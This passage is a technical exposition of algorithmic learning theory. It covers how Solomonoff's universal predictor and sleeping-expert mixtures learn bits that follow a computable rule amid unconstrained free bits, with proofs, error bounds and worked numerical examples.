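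The theorem gives no value for c, which could be very small. If the conversion takes 20 bits, for instance, the argument might guarantee a loss of only about one part in a million. The 0.2 in the table above is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't show that M will reach it.

Lattimore and colleagues also remark that M's probability for the repeated bit never falls below some positive constant. A different conversion shows why. It keeps only the bits a program prints at odd positions and immediately prints each of them twice. If the original program has reached the point just before a patterned bit, the converted one goes on to print that bit correctly. This conversion also lengthens the program by at most a fixed amount, which gives the constant bound. The probability of the wrong bit tends to zero, by the positive result below. Predicting the likelier bit under M is therefore eventually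 right at every patterned position, with or without normalisation.

The free bits of this sequence must be uncomputable, because M converges on every computable sequence. But they are far from random. Each string z has at least about n bits, yet M gives it a probability of around 1/n² because the search program is so short. M therefore saves an unlimited amount on the free bits, as the bound in the previous section requires.

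### Why normalised M learns the rule

The positive result, Theorem 10, concerns computable rules that, after any finite string, predict 0, predict 1 or abstain. If such a rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are correct, the probability that normalised M gives to the predicted bits tends to 1. The predicted bits need not be regularly spaced, and the rule may use all the preceding bits to decide when to predict.

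Let x be the true sequence before some patterned position, r the right bit there and s the wrong one. Normalised M gives the wrong bit the probability M(xs) / (M(xr) + M(xs)), so we need to show that M(xs) becomes negligible compared with M(xr).

M(xs) tends to zero because a sequence can break the rule for the first time only once. The strings xs at different patterned positions are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. This is enough for a computable sequence, since M(xr) stays above a positive constant. On an uncomputable sequence, M(xr) also tends to zero, so the proof must show that M(xs) shrinks faster.

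It does this by comparing M with a second universal function, m. This function is defined using a universal machine with self-delimiting programs, each of which prints one finite string and halts. The value m(x) is the probability that the machine prints exactly x when its input is coin flips, and it equals 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor. A program that prints 110011 counts towards m only for that string, whereas in M a program with this output also counts for its prefixes, such as 1, 11 and 110. The values of m therefore add up to at most 1 over all strings of all lengths, while the values of M keep a positive total at every length.

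In general, the programs of M cannot be converted into self-delimiting programs, because there is no way to tell where their output should end. A broken rule provides an end point, so we can run each program, check its output against the rule, and cut the output off just after the first bit that breaks it. Under the repeat rule, for example, output that starts 11001011 would be cut off after 110010. Any longer program that begins with the same bits produces the same cut-off output, so we only need to keep the shortest. The remaining programs are prefix-free (none of them is the beginning of another), as self-delimiting programs must be.

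Every program that counts towards M(xs) breaks the rule for the first time at s, so its output is cut to exactly xs. M(xs) is therefore the total weight of some self-delimiting programs for xs. Since m is universal among such assignments, M(xs) is at most a constant times m(xs). Changing the last bit of a string takes only a few extra bits of program, so m(xs) and m(xr) are equal up to another constant factor. Together these steps give

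M(xs) / M(xr) ≤ constant × m(xr) / M(xr).

The final step uses a lemma: along every infinite sequence, the ratio of m to M tends to zero. In other words, programs that print exactly the string so far and halt eventually have negligible weight beside those that print the string and may continue. The odds of the wrong bit against the right one therefore tend to zero, and normalised M's probability for the right bit tends to 1. (The last line of the 2011 proof mistakenly gives the limit for the wrong bit as 1.)

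The simplest example is the rule "every bit is 0" on a sequence of 0s. If a 1 follows n zeros, the result is the string 00…01. Since n can be computed from any program that prints this string, both m and M give the string a probability of about 2^−K(n). M gives the n zeros at least a constant probability, so the conditional probability of a 1 after them is about 2^−K(n), which tends to zero as n grows. For the strings that end in 1, the ratio of m to M doesn't shrink as n grows. This does not contradict the lemma, which is about longer and longer prefixes of one infinite sequence, because each of these strings departs from the sequence of 0s at a different point.

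The theorem makes no assumption about the free bits and holds for every individual sequence, not just with probability 1. It therefore applies even when an adversary chooses the free bits or when they record which programs halt. In the halting case, the previous section's bound placed no fixed limit on the loss. M can greatly reduce its loss on such free bits, but the models responsible for that reduction cannot keep much weight while repeatedly breaking the rule.

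M also differs in this way from the infinite mixture that failed, whose prior penalized longer stored lists too little. In M, a program that prints an initial stretch of the sequence and then breaks the rule can be turned into a self-delimiting description of that stretch. By the lemma, the programs that may continue outweigh such descriptions, whatever the free bits are.

Lattimore and colleagues concluded that a method inspired by Solomonoff's could be effective at online classification even if the inputs have no structure. They proved the result only for binary sequences but expected the same proof to work for any finite alphabet. They didn't establish how quickly the errors shrink, and the result doesn't cover rules that give probabilities instead of certain predictions. It also doesn't cover a simpler predictor that Sterkenburg mentions, a mixture over only the computable distributions.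 That mixture loses no probability, so it needs no normalisation. But the proof doesn't apply to it, because the proof requires approximating the weight of the rule-breaking programs from below, and no procedure lists the computable distributions.

### Rules that may never give an answer

Theorem 10 requires the rule to return an answer after every finite string, even if the answer is to abstain. Theorem 11 allows the rule to run forever on some strings, provided it gives an answer after every initial segment of the actual sequence.

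Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a sequence p¹b¹p²b²p³b³…, in which each p is a self-delimiting program that prints at least one bit and each b is the first bit it prints. Once a complete program has appeared, the rule runs it and predicts its first output bit. The rule would get stuck on a program that printed nothing, but this sequence contains none. Normalised M therefore learns to predict each b, whichever programs appear in the sequence.

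The proof checks the outputs of all programs in parallel and cuts off an output only once the rule has returned a result at every position up to the first mistake. If the rule never returns a result at one of these positions, the output is never cut. The proof still works because every program that counts towards M(xs) prints the true past x before the wrong bit, and the rule returns a result everywhere along the true past.

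A rule that abstains by never answering is harder to handle. In one example, the nth bit of the sequence is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. One rule runs the nth program and predicts 1 if it halts. This rule predicts every 1 and is never wrong, but at each 0 it runs forever without explicitly abstaining. No computable rule could predict the same 1s and explicitly abstain at the 0s, since it would solve the halting problem. The proof does not work for rules like this because identifying an output's first mistake requires knowing that the rule abstained or was right at every earlier position, and a rule that has not answered yet may still answer. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the theorem is false for such rules, but listed the question as open.

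### The missing lemma and the choice of M

The rest of the positive proof is short and appears in full, but the lemma about m and M was not public. The 2011 paper credits it to an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, restated the result and thanked Miller for a copy of the note. They also showed that on some sequences the ratios of m to M tend to zero so slowly that their sum is infinite. In October 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov wrote that they had not found a public version of the lemma's proof.

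Their own paper removes most of the difficulty. It proves the limit in Theorem 10 without the lemma, for any pattern that a program can decide. The 2010 lemma also follows in a few lines from one step of that proof, so Theorem 11 does not depend on the unpublished note either.

For a fixed whole number C, this step constructs a semimeasure B while approximating m from below. Whenever m exceeds B/C at C nested strings (each the beginning of the next), the construction raises B at the longest string and all its beginnings, by just enough that m no longer exceeds B/C at one of the C strings. Each increase of size δ reduces the excess of m over B/C by δ/C at each of the C strings, or δ in total. Since the values of m sum to at most 1, so do the increases, and B is therefore a semimeasure. When the process is complete, every infinite sequence has fewer than C beginnings at which m exceeds B/C.

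B is lower semicomputable, and C is the only parameter its program needs, so M is at least a constant times 2^−K(C) × B. If C = 2^i, which takes about 2 log₂ i bits to describe, then on any infinite sequence m/M is at most a constant times i²/2^i, with fewer than 2^i exceptions. Since i can be arbitrarily large, the ratio tends to zero.

The negative result, by contrast, has a complete proof, but it depends on how one defines M. Lattimore and colleagues define M through a universal machine and state that their results hold for any universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov let M be any maximal lower semicomputable semimeasure, meaning one that dominates all the others. They think the negative result holds for some of these but not all. The two statements are compatible because Wood and colleagues had shown that the class of maximal semimeasures is strictly larger than the class that universal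 machines produce.

The negative result fails for at least one dominant semimeasure, which can be built by modifying a universal machine. The modified machine tosses a fair coin before running the original. On heads, it prints each of the original's odd-position bits twice without waiting, as in the conversion described earlier. On tails, it holds back all output until the program breaks the repeat rule, then prints everything, including whatever follows. The output can never stop just before a patterned bit while the rule still holds, because on heads the copy comes at once and on tails nothing appears until the rule has been broken.

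The resulting semimeasure gives every string at least half the probability that M does, because the heads case covers the strings that obey the rule and the tails case covers those that break it. It is therefore dominant, like M. On a sequence that obeys the repeat rule, its probabilities for 0 and 1 already add up to 1 at every patterned position, so normalising would change nothing there. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove their positive result for every maximal semimeasure, so the probability this semimeasure gives the repeated bit tends to 1 without rescaling. This semimeasure is not a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because such a mixture gives positive weight to some that lose probability at every string, and so loses probability at every string itself.

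## How fast the errors on the patterned bits shrink

The error of Solomonoff's predictor at a position is the probability that normalised M gives to the wrong bit. If a self-delimiting program of k bits prints the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit program, k ln 2 is about 69, so ignoring the constant, the error can reach 1/2 at no more than 138 positions.

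*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives a short proof that works for any mixture. If the mixture assigns probability p to the correct bit, its error 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), the log loss in natural logarithms. By dominance, these losses sum to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model. With w = 2^−k, this bound equals k ln 2.

The errors need not fall steadily, even though their total is limited. In the 2009 list of open problems, Hutter points out that M's error at position t is at least about 2^−K(t), so it jumps at positions with short descriptions. Ignoring constants, position 2^20 takes about 9 bits to describe, so the error there is at least about 1/400. Most positions of that size take 20 bits or more, and their errors can be below one in a million.

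Hutter's proof doesn't carry over to a sequence in which only some bits are patterned. The loss on the patterned bits can then grow by as much as the mixture M saves on the free bits, so the proof gives no fixed limit when M can partly predict the free bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the errors on the patterned bits still always add up to at most a constant times the complexity of the rule. They hoped so, but expected that any proof would need a different approach.

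### The bounds

Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed in October 2026 that, for some computable rules, the total error grows without bound, though very slowly. They also proved upper bounds on its growth. In the table below, N is the number of bits seen so far, logarithms have base 2, and k is the length of a program that decides, for any finite string, whether it obeys the rule. The power γ can be any fixed number above 1.

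| Sum over the patterned positions | Rules covered | Bound, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first N bits | Some computable rule, on suitable strings for infinitely many N | At least log N / (log log N)² |
| Errors in the first N bits | Any rule with a k-bit program | At most k² 2^k (log N)² (log log N)² |
| Errors raised to the power γ, over the infinite sequence | Any rule with a k-bit program | At most k^(2γ) 2^(γk) |
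| Errors raised to the power γ, over the infinite sequence | Classifiers that a k-bit program computes within a fixed time limit | At most k^(1+γ) (log k)^(2γ) |

The rule in the lower bound can be as simple as "every even bit is 0". The growth is too slow to notice in practice. If N is 2^64, log N / (log log N)² is 64/36, or about 1.8. If N is 2^1024, which is far more bits than anyone could store, it is only about 10. The lower and upper bounds also don't match, since the lower bound grows roughly like log N and the upper bound roughly like (log N)².

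Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would behave similarly. They tend to zero, but their total is about 14 after a million terms and 28 after a trillion, and it eventually passes any number. Their squares add up to only about 1.64. M's errors are much less regular, but M can also become almost certain of the patterned bits in the end even though no constant limits its total error.

The number of mistakes on the patterned bits depends on how one uses the forecasts. Always guessing the likelier bit leads to only finitely many mistakes. If one instead draws each guess at random, with the probabilities that M gives, the expected number of mistakes equals the total error. If that total is infinite, the mistakes will continue forever with probability 1, though less and less often.

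A limit on the sum of the squared errors also gives a maximum number of large errors, which convergence alone does not. If the squared errors add up to at most S, the error can exceed 1% at no more than 10,000 × S patterned positions, whatever the free bits are.

A theorem that Andreev and Kumok proved in 2014 implies that the total error is infinite on some single infinite sequence. The lower bound alone doesn't show this, because it concerns finite strings of increasing length, and the bad string of one length need not begin the next. In the zero version, let x be the free bits seen before some patterned position. A program that prints x and halts needs only a small change to print the sequence so far and then break the rule, so M gives the rule-breaking string a probability of at least a constant times m(x). The probability that M gives to the sequence so far followed by another bit, whether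 0 or 1, is at most a constant times M(x), because a program can delete the patterned 0s from its output. The error is therefore at least a constant times m(x)/M(x), and Andreev and Kumok proved that these ratios have an infinite sum along some sequences.

They also showed that such a sequence can record which numbers belong to a set whose members a program can list. The record of which programs halt is also a record of such a set, and the earlier bound based on savings gave no fixed limit for it.

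### A game of weights and flow

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced for their theorem. Two players, Alice and Bob, play on the tree of binary strings, in which each string x branches into x0 and x1. Alice places weights on strings, with a total of at most 1. Bob has a flow of 1 at the root and sends it down the tree, though he may hold some back for later. The flows at x0 and x1 can never add up to more than the flow at x. Both players can raise their numbers at each turn but never lower them. Alice wins if the ratios of weight to flow along some branch add up to more than a target s.

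In the zero version, the strings in the game contain only the free bits. Suppose the free bits so far are 10. The sequence so far is then 100, where the middle 0 is a patterned bit, and the next bit must be 0. The weight at 10 stands for M(1001), the probability that the sequence starts with 100 and then breaks the rule. The flow at 10 stands for M(1000) + M(1001), the probability that the sequence starts with 100 and continues with either bit. The weight divided by the flow equals the error of normalised M. The weights total at most 1 because a sequence can break the rule for the first time only once.

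A computable winning strategy for either player gives a bound on M's errors. For the upper bound, Alice ignores Bob and copies M's rule-breaking probabilities as a program approximates them from below, while Bob plays his winning strategy. His flow is then lower semicomputable, so M gives the rule-following strings at least a constant fraction of it, and M's errors are at most a constant times the ratios in the game. For the lower bound, Bob copies M while Alice plays her winning strategy. M then gives the rule-breaking strings at least a constant fraction of her weights, so its errors are at least a constant times the ratios.

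Andreev and Kumok describe a short game in which Alice tries to get ratios of her amount to Bob's that total more than 1. She starts by putting 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00, and keeps 1/2 in reserve. If Bob sends less than 1/2 to the string 0, her ratios on 0 and 00 are both above 1/2, so she has already won. If he sends more than 1/2, say 0.6, at most 0.4 can reach the string 1. Alice puts her reserve there, for a ratio of at least 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

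Bob's only other choice is to send exactly 1/2 to the string 0 and pass all of it on to 00, which keeps the total at 1. Alice then puts her reserve on 01. Bob can raise the flow at 0 to 1, but he has already sent 1/2 to 00, so at most 1/2 can reach 01. The branch through 0 and 01 therefore has a total of at least 1/4 + 1 = 1.25.

Alice wins because Bob has to commit his flow before he knows where she will put the rest of the weight. If she had to place all her weight at once, he could divide the flow at every branching in proportion to the weight on each side, and no branch would total more than 1. For example, if she put 1/4 on 0, 1/4 on 00 and 1/2 on 01, he would send everything to 0, then 1/3 to 00 and 2/3 to 01, and both branches would total 1. Andreev and Kumok note that Bob could do this against any computable strategy if he had an oracle for the halting problem, because he could then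 find the final weights in advance. No program can find them in advance for every computable strategy.

### Why the squares have a finite sum

For powers above 1, Bob has a strategy that works on every branch of the infinite tree. It extends Bauwens and Kuznetsov's strategy for an easier game, which Alice wins if C nested strings all have ratios above 1/C. The previous section described that strategy as the construction of a semimeasure B. In the full game, Bob applies the same idea to the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at once. For the threshold 2^−i, he waits until i(i + 1)2^i nested strings all have ratios above it. He then sends extra flow through all of them to the longest, just enough to bring one ratio down to the threshold.

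He never runs out of flow, because the extra flow adds up to at most 1, as it does in the easier game. Each push for the threshold 2^−i passes through i(i + 1) times as many strings as the easier game would need, so the extra flow for that threshold adds up to at most 1/(i(i + 1)). Over all the thresholds, these bounds sum to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

After each of Bob's replies, every branch has fewer than i(i + 1)2^i strings with a ratio above 2^−i. The table shows the maximum possible contribution from the strings in some of these ranges.

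| Ratio of weight to flow | Most strings on one branch | Most they add to the sum | Most they add to the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 23 | 11.5 | 5.75 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 95 | 23.8 | 5.94 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 319 | 39.9 | 4.98 |
| 1/1024 to 1/512 | 112,639 | 220 | 0.43 |

The limits for the plain sum keep growing as the ratios get smaller, so they do not bound its total. The limits for the squares eventually shrink quickly, and their total over all the ranges is less than 32. Up to three strings on a branch may still have ratios above 1. To control these, Bob uses half of his flow to follow Alice's weights directly, which keeps every ratio at or below 2. With this change, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's formula gives a target of 268 for the squares, which Alice can never exceed. Powers closer to 1 have larger but still finite targets.

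The same method gives the upper bound on the plain sum for the first N bits. Only about log N thresholds matter on strings of that length, and Bob can limit each one's contribution to at most about 2 log N, which gives a total proportional to (log N)². The extra factor of (log log N)² comes from using one strategy for all lengths at once.

The exponential factors in the table of bounds come from the last step, which replaces Bob's flow with M. Bob has to know the rule to send his flow along it, so a program for his flow must contain a program for the rule. A k-bit program takes about k + 2 log k bits in self-delimiting form, so M is only guaranteed to be at least about 1/(k² 2^k) times his flow. The errors may then be k² 2^k times as large as the ratios in the game. For a fixed simple rule such as "every even bit is 0", this factor is only a constant. It matters when a learner has to find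 an unknown rule, because ten more bits in the rule's program multiply the bound on the sum of squares by more than a million.

### Why the errors themselves do not

Alice's strategy for the plain sum starts from a total of 1. She can always reach this total by putting all her weight on one string, because the flow there is at most 1. Andreev and Kumok show how to turn any strategy that reaches a total of s into one that reaches a slightly higher total.

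To get from 1 to 1.1, for example, Alice can put 0.1 on the string 0 and divide her remaining 0.9 into twenty parts of 0.045. She places these parts one at a time on twenty separate strings that all begin with 0. At any point she can instead put everything she has left on the string 1, and this threat limits how much flow Bob can send to 0.

After Alice has placed one part, she has 0.855 left. If Bob has sent 0.223 or more to the string 0, at most 0.777 can reach the string 1, so Alice puts the 0.855 there and gets a ratio of 1.1. Bob must therefore keep the flow at 0 below 0.223. The weight of 0.1 on that string then gives a ratio of about 0.45. To keep the branch below 1.1, he has to hold the ratio at the first of the twenty strings below about 0.65. That string has a weight of 0.045, so it needs a flow of 0.069.

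The threat weakens as Alice's reserve runs down, and at the last of the twenty strings Bob needs a flow of only 0.045. The flows he needs at all twenty strings still add up to about 1.01, but he has only 1, so at some point he fails and Alice reaches 1.1. Without the threat, he could send everything to the string 0 at the start, and the weight of 0.1 there would add only 0.1 to the total.

To increase the total further, Alice replaces each single weight with a scaled-down copy of the strategy she already has. The same calculation works at any total s, as long as the gain is below e^−(s+1) and she divides her weight into enough parts. That limit is about 0.135 when s is 1 and about 0.00002 when s is 10. The gains never shrink to zero at any finite total, so she can eventually pass every target. But each further unit takes exponentially more steps and exponentially longer strings, so the total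 she can reach on strings of length N is proportional to log N.

Passing from Alice's weights to M weakens the lower bound a little more, because a program for her strategy has to contain N. Bauwens and Kuznetsov choose lengths of the form 2^(2^i), which have very short descriptions, so the bound is divided by only about (log log N)².

### Classifiers and the halving argument

For online classification, Bauwens and Kuznetsov replace the exponential bound with a polynomial one if a k-bit program computes the labels within a time limit fixed in advance. The inputs can be any strings in any order. If the program's length rises from 20 to 30 bits, the bound on the sum of squares grows by a factor of about 6, compared with about 5 million for the general-rule bound.

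The improvement comes from a strategy for Bob that works against all the short classifiers at once, so a program for his flow only has to contain k. There are 2^k − 1 programs shorter than k bits, and the classifiers they compute can be listed because the time limit allows any program that takes too long to be cut off. But if Bob played a separate game for each classifier, he would have to divide his flow into almost 2^k parts, which would bring back the exponential factor.

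Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid this with an idea from the halving algorithm, for which they cite a 1988 paper by Nick Littlestone. The halving algorithm starts with a finite list of classifiers and predicts whichever label most of them give. After a mistake, it discards the classifiers that were wrong, which are at least half of those left. With seven classifiers, for instance, at most three survive the first mistake and at most one survives the second. If one of the seven is always right, the algorithm makes at most two mistakes.

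The proof uses these majority votes to divide the strings into k groups, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov call forests. The first forest contains the strings whose labels always agree with the majority. When a label goes against the majority, the string moves to the next forest, where the classifiers still consistent with it vote again. Each move leaves fewer than half as many classifiers as before, so k forests are enough. A sequence that obeys one of the classifiers passes through at most k forests and never returns to one it has left.

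Bob then plays one game per forest, so he divides his flow into k parts instead of nearly 2^k. This makes the ratios larger by a factor proportional to k. Raising them to the power γ and summing over up to k forests gives the factor k^(1+γ). The games don't cover the errors at the moves between forests, but there are at most k of these errors, and the half of Bob's flow that follows Alice's probabilities keeps each ratio there at or below 2. A further factor of (log k)^(2γ) comes from describing k, rounded up to a power of two.

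The plain sum of errors can still grow without bound in online classification, even for the classifier that labels every input 0. The lower bound is the same as before, with N now counting the inputs. The sum grows because M forecasts the inputs, and a predictor that never forecasts them can keep the sum finite.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov say they don't know whether a polynomial bound also holds for general rules. The halving argument requires all the candidate rules to make predictions at the same positions, as classifiers do. General rules can differ about which bits are patterned, so one rule may require a 0 where another allows either bit. A majority vote on the next bit then doesn't divide the rules as the proof requires. The exponential bound may be much too high, but nobody has proved a better one or found a family of rules that requires a bound that large.

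## Mixing rules that abstain on the free bits

M's total error on the patterned bits can grow without limit because M forecasts the free bits too. A simpler method mixes rules that forecast only the patterned bits, and leaves a rule's weight unchanged when that rule abstains. The free bits then cannot lower a correct rule's weight, and the total error on the patterned bits has a fixed limit whatever the free bits are.

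Researchers in online learning use the terms "specialist" and "sleeping expert" for a predictor that may abstain. A specialist is awake at the positions where it makes a forecast and asleep at the others. A complete model is a specialist that is always awake, so one mixture can contain both complete models and predictors that abstain.

### The algorithm and its bound

The algorithm dates from 1997, when Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, adapted the Bayesian mixture to predictors that abstain. Each specialist starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each position, the algorithm does the following:

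1. It finds out which specialists are awake.
2. It forecasts the weighted average of their forecasts, using only the awake specialists' weights and rescaling them to add up to 1.
3. When the bit arrives, it multiplies each awake specialist's weight by the probability that the specialist gave to the bit, divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it.
4. It leaves the weights of the sleeping specialists unchanged.

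For example, suppose that three specialists have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the third is asleep. If the other two give a 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mixture's probability of a 1 is (0.27 + 0.05)/0.4 = 0.8. If the bit is 1, their weights become 0.3375 and 0.0625, and if it is 0, they become 0.15 and 0.25. The two weights add up to 0.4 in either case, so weight moves only between the specialists that are awake, and the third keeps its 0.6.

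The bound follows from step 3. Take a specialist with prior weight w. Its current weight is w times a product of ratios, one for each position at which it was awake, and each ratio is the specialist's probability for the bit divided by the mixture's. No weight can exceed 1, so the product is at most 1/w. Taking logarithms gives

mixture's loss − specialist's loss ≤ log₂(1/w),

where both losses count only the positions at which the specialist was awake. The earlier bound for complete models had an extra term, the number of bits that the mixture saved on the free bits. Here that term is gone, because a rule that sleeps at the free positions has no loss there to compare.

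The bound holds for every sequence. Freund and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which an adversary chooses which specialists are awake and what they forecast, then sees the mixture's forecast and chooses the next bit.

This fixes the example with models A and B, in which the mixture settled on B's forecast of 0.75 for a patterned 0. Suppose we replace A with a specialist that gives 0 a probability of 1 at even positions and abstains at odd ones, and start with equal weights. At odd positions only B makes a forecast, so the mixture uses it and the weights stay the same. At even positions, each 0 multiplies the ratio of the specialist's weight to B's by 4/3. After ten pairs, the mixture gives the next patterned 0 a probability of about 0.987, and its total loss on the patterned bits never exceeds one bit. It ends up with B's forecasts for the free bits and A's for the patterned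 ones, although no model in the class has both.

Adding other hypotheses does little harm. In the earlier infinite class of models that stored longer and longer lists of free bits, the mixture gave the wrong bit a probability of about 1/4 at every tenth patterned position, forever. If we add a specialist for the rule and give it half the total weight, the mixture loses at most one bit in total on the patterned bits. An error of 1/4 loses 0.415 bits, so errors of that size can happen at most twice. If we then gave half the total weight to any other hypotheses, even one that predicts the free bits perfectly, the limit would rise by only one bit.

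### Four rules for the even bit

Suppose a learner has four rules for the even bits, each with a weight of 1/4. One rule always predicts 0, another copies the preceding bit, a third predicts the opposite of the preceding bit, and the last alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. All four abstain at odd positions. The sequence starts with the pairs 00, 11, 11, 00, so the copying rule gets all four even bits right.

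| Pair | Always 0 | Copy | Opposite | Alternate | Mixture's forecast for the right bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | out | 1 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 11 | out | 1 | out | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 00 | out | 0 | out | out | 1 | 0 |

A rule loses all its weight at its first mistake. The total loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most the bound allows. The copying rule then has all the weight, so later patterned bits add no loss.

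The free bits affect when these losses occur but cannot raise the total above two bits. If the free bits had alternated 0, 1, 0, 1, the copying and alternating rules would have agreed at every pair, and the total loss would have stayed at one bit. An adversary could alternate the free bits for a million pairs and then break the pattern, which would add the second bit of loss. The bound therefore limits the total loss but not how long the learner takes to find the rule.

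The bound on the mixture's loss also limits the number of poor forecasts on the patterned bits. If the true rule has a prior weight of 1/1000, the loss on these bits is at most log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits. A forecast that gives the right bit a probability of 0.9 or less loses at least 0.152 bits, so the mixture can make at most 65 such forecasts. The probabilities it gives to the wrong values of the patterned bits add up to at most ln 1000, or about 6.9.

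The learner doesn't have to know in advance which positions follow a rule. There are 55 sets of regularly spaced positions with a spacing from 1 to 10, such as every third position starting from the second. For each set, the learner can include one specialist that always forecasts 0 there and another that always forecasts 1. Each of these 110 specialists gets a weight of 1/220, and a fair-coin model that is always awake gets the remaining half. If every even bit is 0, the mixture loses at most log₂ 220, or 7.8 bits, on all the even positions together. An earlier remedy updated the weights only at the patterned positions, so someone had to identify those positions for the learner.

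Specialists can also learn a rule in parts. In an example from Freund and colleagues, the forecast of each bit depends on the k bits before it. For k = 5 there are 32 possible contexts, so a rule is a table with 32 entries, and a mixture of complete predictors would need a weight for each of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible tables. Freund and colleagues instead use 64 specialists, one for each combination of a context and a forecast, and only two are awake at any position. The guarantee relative to the best table is the same, and having only 64 weights makes the calculation practical.

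Freund and colleagues credit the idea of letting experts abstain to Avrim Blum, whose bound assumed that at least one infallible specialist is awake at every step. Freund and colleagues had in mind tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, with a specialist for each word or combination of words that is awake only when an article contains it. The method is still in use. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), for example, combines temperature forecasts and wakes specialized experts only when they should predict well.

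### Abstaining as agreement with the mixture

Leaving a sleeping specialist's weight unchanged might look like a departure from Bayes' rule, but it is the same as applying Bayes' rule to a specialist that repeats the mixture's own forecast while asleep. This seems circular, since the mixture's forecast is an average that includes the sleeping specialists. But the equation has a unique solution. Let W be the total weight of the awake specialists, S the weighted sum of their forecasts, and p the mixture's forecast. Then

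p = S + (1 − W)p,

which gives p = S/W, the forecast in step 2 of the algorithm. With the three specialists above, S is 0.32 and W is 0.4, so p is 0.8. Including the sleeping specialist at 0.8 leaves the average where it was, because 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.8. When a 1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the sleeping specialist's weight by 0.8/0.8, which changes nothing.

The bound then follows from ordinary dominance. The completed specialist and the mixture have the same loss wherever the specialist abstains, so those losses cancel and the bound compares their losses only at the positions where the specialist predicts.

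Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth use this reading in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, where sleeping specialists "go with the rest". They compare it to a democracy, where people who abstain in effect endorse the choice of those who vote. They credit the idea to Chernov and Vovk's *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009). Chernov and Vovk also give another derivation, in a setting where each expert scores the learner with a loss function it chooses and may change at every step. A sleeping expert uses a loss function that is always zero, so the learner can lose nothing against that expert while it sleeps. Chernov and Vovk proved such bounds for a wide class of loss functions, including squared error.

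If every specialist is asleep, W is 0 and the equation reduces to p = p, so any forecast satisfies it. This happens at the free positions in the four-rule example. Forecasting 1/2 there, or using an unrelated predictor, does not affect the bound on the patterned bits.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, call the method the "abstention trick". They note that sleeping specialists' weights stay exactly the same only under log loss. Under squared error, for example, a sleeping specialist's weight can rise but can't fall. They also use the method to add new experts while the sequence is running, by treating each one as asleep until it joins. If a learner has added 1,000 rules so far and gives them all equal weight, the mixture's loss since any one of them joined exceeds that rule's loss over the same period by at most log₂ 1000, or about ten bits.

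A sleeping specialist completed in this way is a full probability distribution, but its forecasts depend on the mixture's, so it can be specified only after the rest of the mixture is chosen. A predictor could also treat its own forecasts as a hypothesis, which raises separate questions of computability.

### A universal mixture for the patterned bits

Solomonoff's predictor has a counterpart that forecasts only the patterned bits. Chernov, Shen and colleagues, in *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, introduce the idea with a tournament in which a referee tosses a coin before each game. If the referee is honest, no function of the earlier results should predict the tosses, and the probability that a given function predicts N tosses correctly is 2^−N. But nobody has a probability distribution for the games' results. The tosses may even influence the games, so later results could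 reveal a toss.

An online probability distribution covers such cases. It gives probabilities for each toss, conditional on everything before it, but none for the games. Its value for a history is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tosses so far, so a game's result doesn't change it. In the problem of selected bits, the patterned bits correspond to the tosses and the free bits to the games. The distribution for the rule "every even bit is 0" has the value 1 for every history that obeys the rule and 0 for every other.

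Events that involve the games have no single probability, so Chernov and colleagues define an event's upper probability as the highest probability that any complete distribution with the same toss probabilities gives it. Suppose that each game also produces a single bit. The upper probability that a fair toss matches the previous game is 1/2. The upper probability that it matches the next game is 1, because the players could see the toss and arrange a match. They could also arrange a mismatch, so the upper probability of that is 1 as well.

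An online semimeasure relaxes the definition by letting some probability disappear at each patterned bit, as M does at every bit. It corresponds to an interactive machine that reads a free bit, computes using random coin flips, and then either prints its forecast of the patterned bit or runs forever. The machine can read the next free bit only after printing. Chernov and colleagues proved that the online semimeasures that a program can approximate from below include one, M_on, that is the largest up to a constant factor. M_on corresponds to a universal machine that picks an interactive machine at random and runs it.

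In an appendix, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that M_on learns a computable classifier about as fast as M learns a wholly computable sequence. If a self-delimiting program of k bits computes the correct label for every input, the errors of M_on on the labels add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. This bound holds for input strings of any length, in any order.

As in the proof for computable sequences, the error at each label is at most the log loss there, in natural logarithms. Each forecast is the value of M_on after the label divided by its value before. Inputs leave the value unchanged, so the product of all the forecasts telescopes. For example, if the value falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.36, the forecasts are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and their product is 0.36. The errors add up to 0.8, which is less than the total log loss of ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02. The value never falls below a constant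 times 2^−k, because the universal machine picks the correct k-bit program with about that probability and the program never makes a mistake. The total loss is therefore at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

With M, the factors from the free bits remain in the product, so this argument gives no fixed limit. M_on also needs no rescaling, because a program gains no weight by predicting the free bits and loses all its weight if it stops at a patterned bit.

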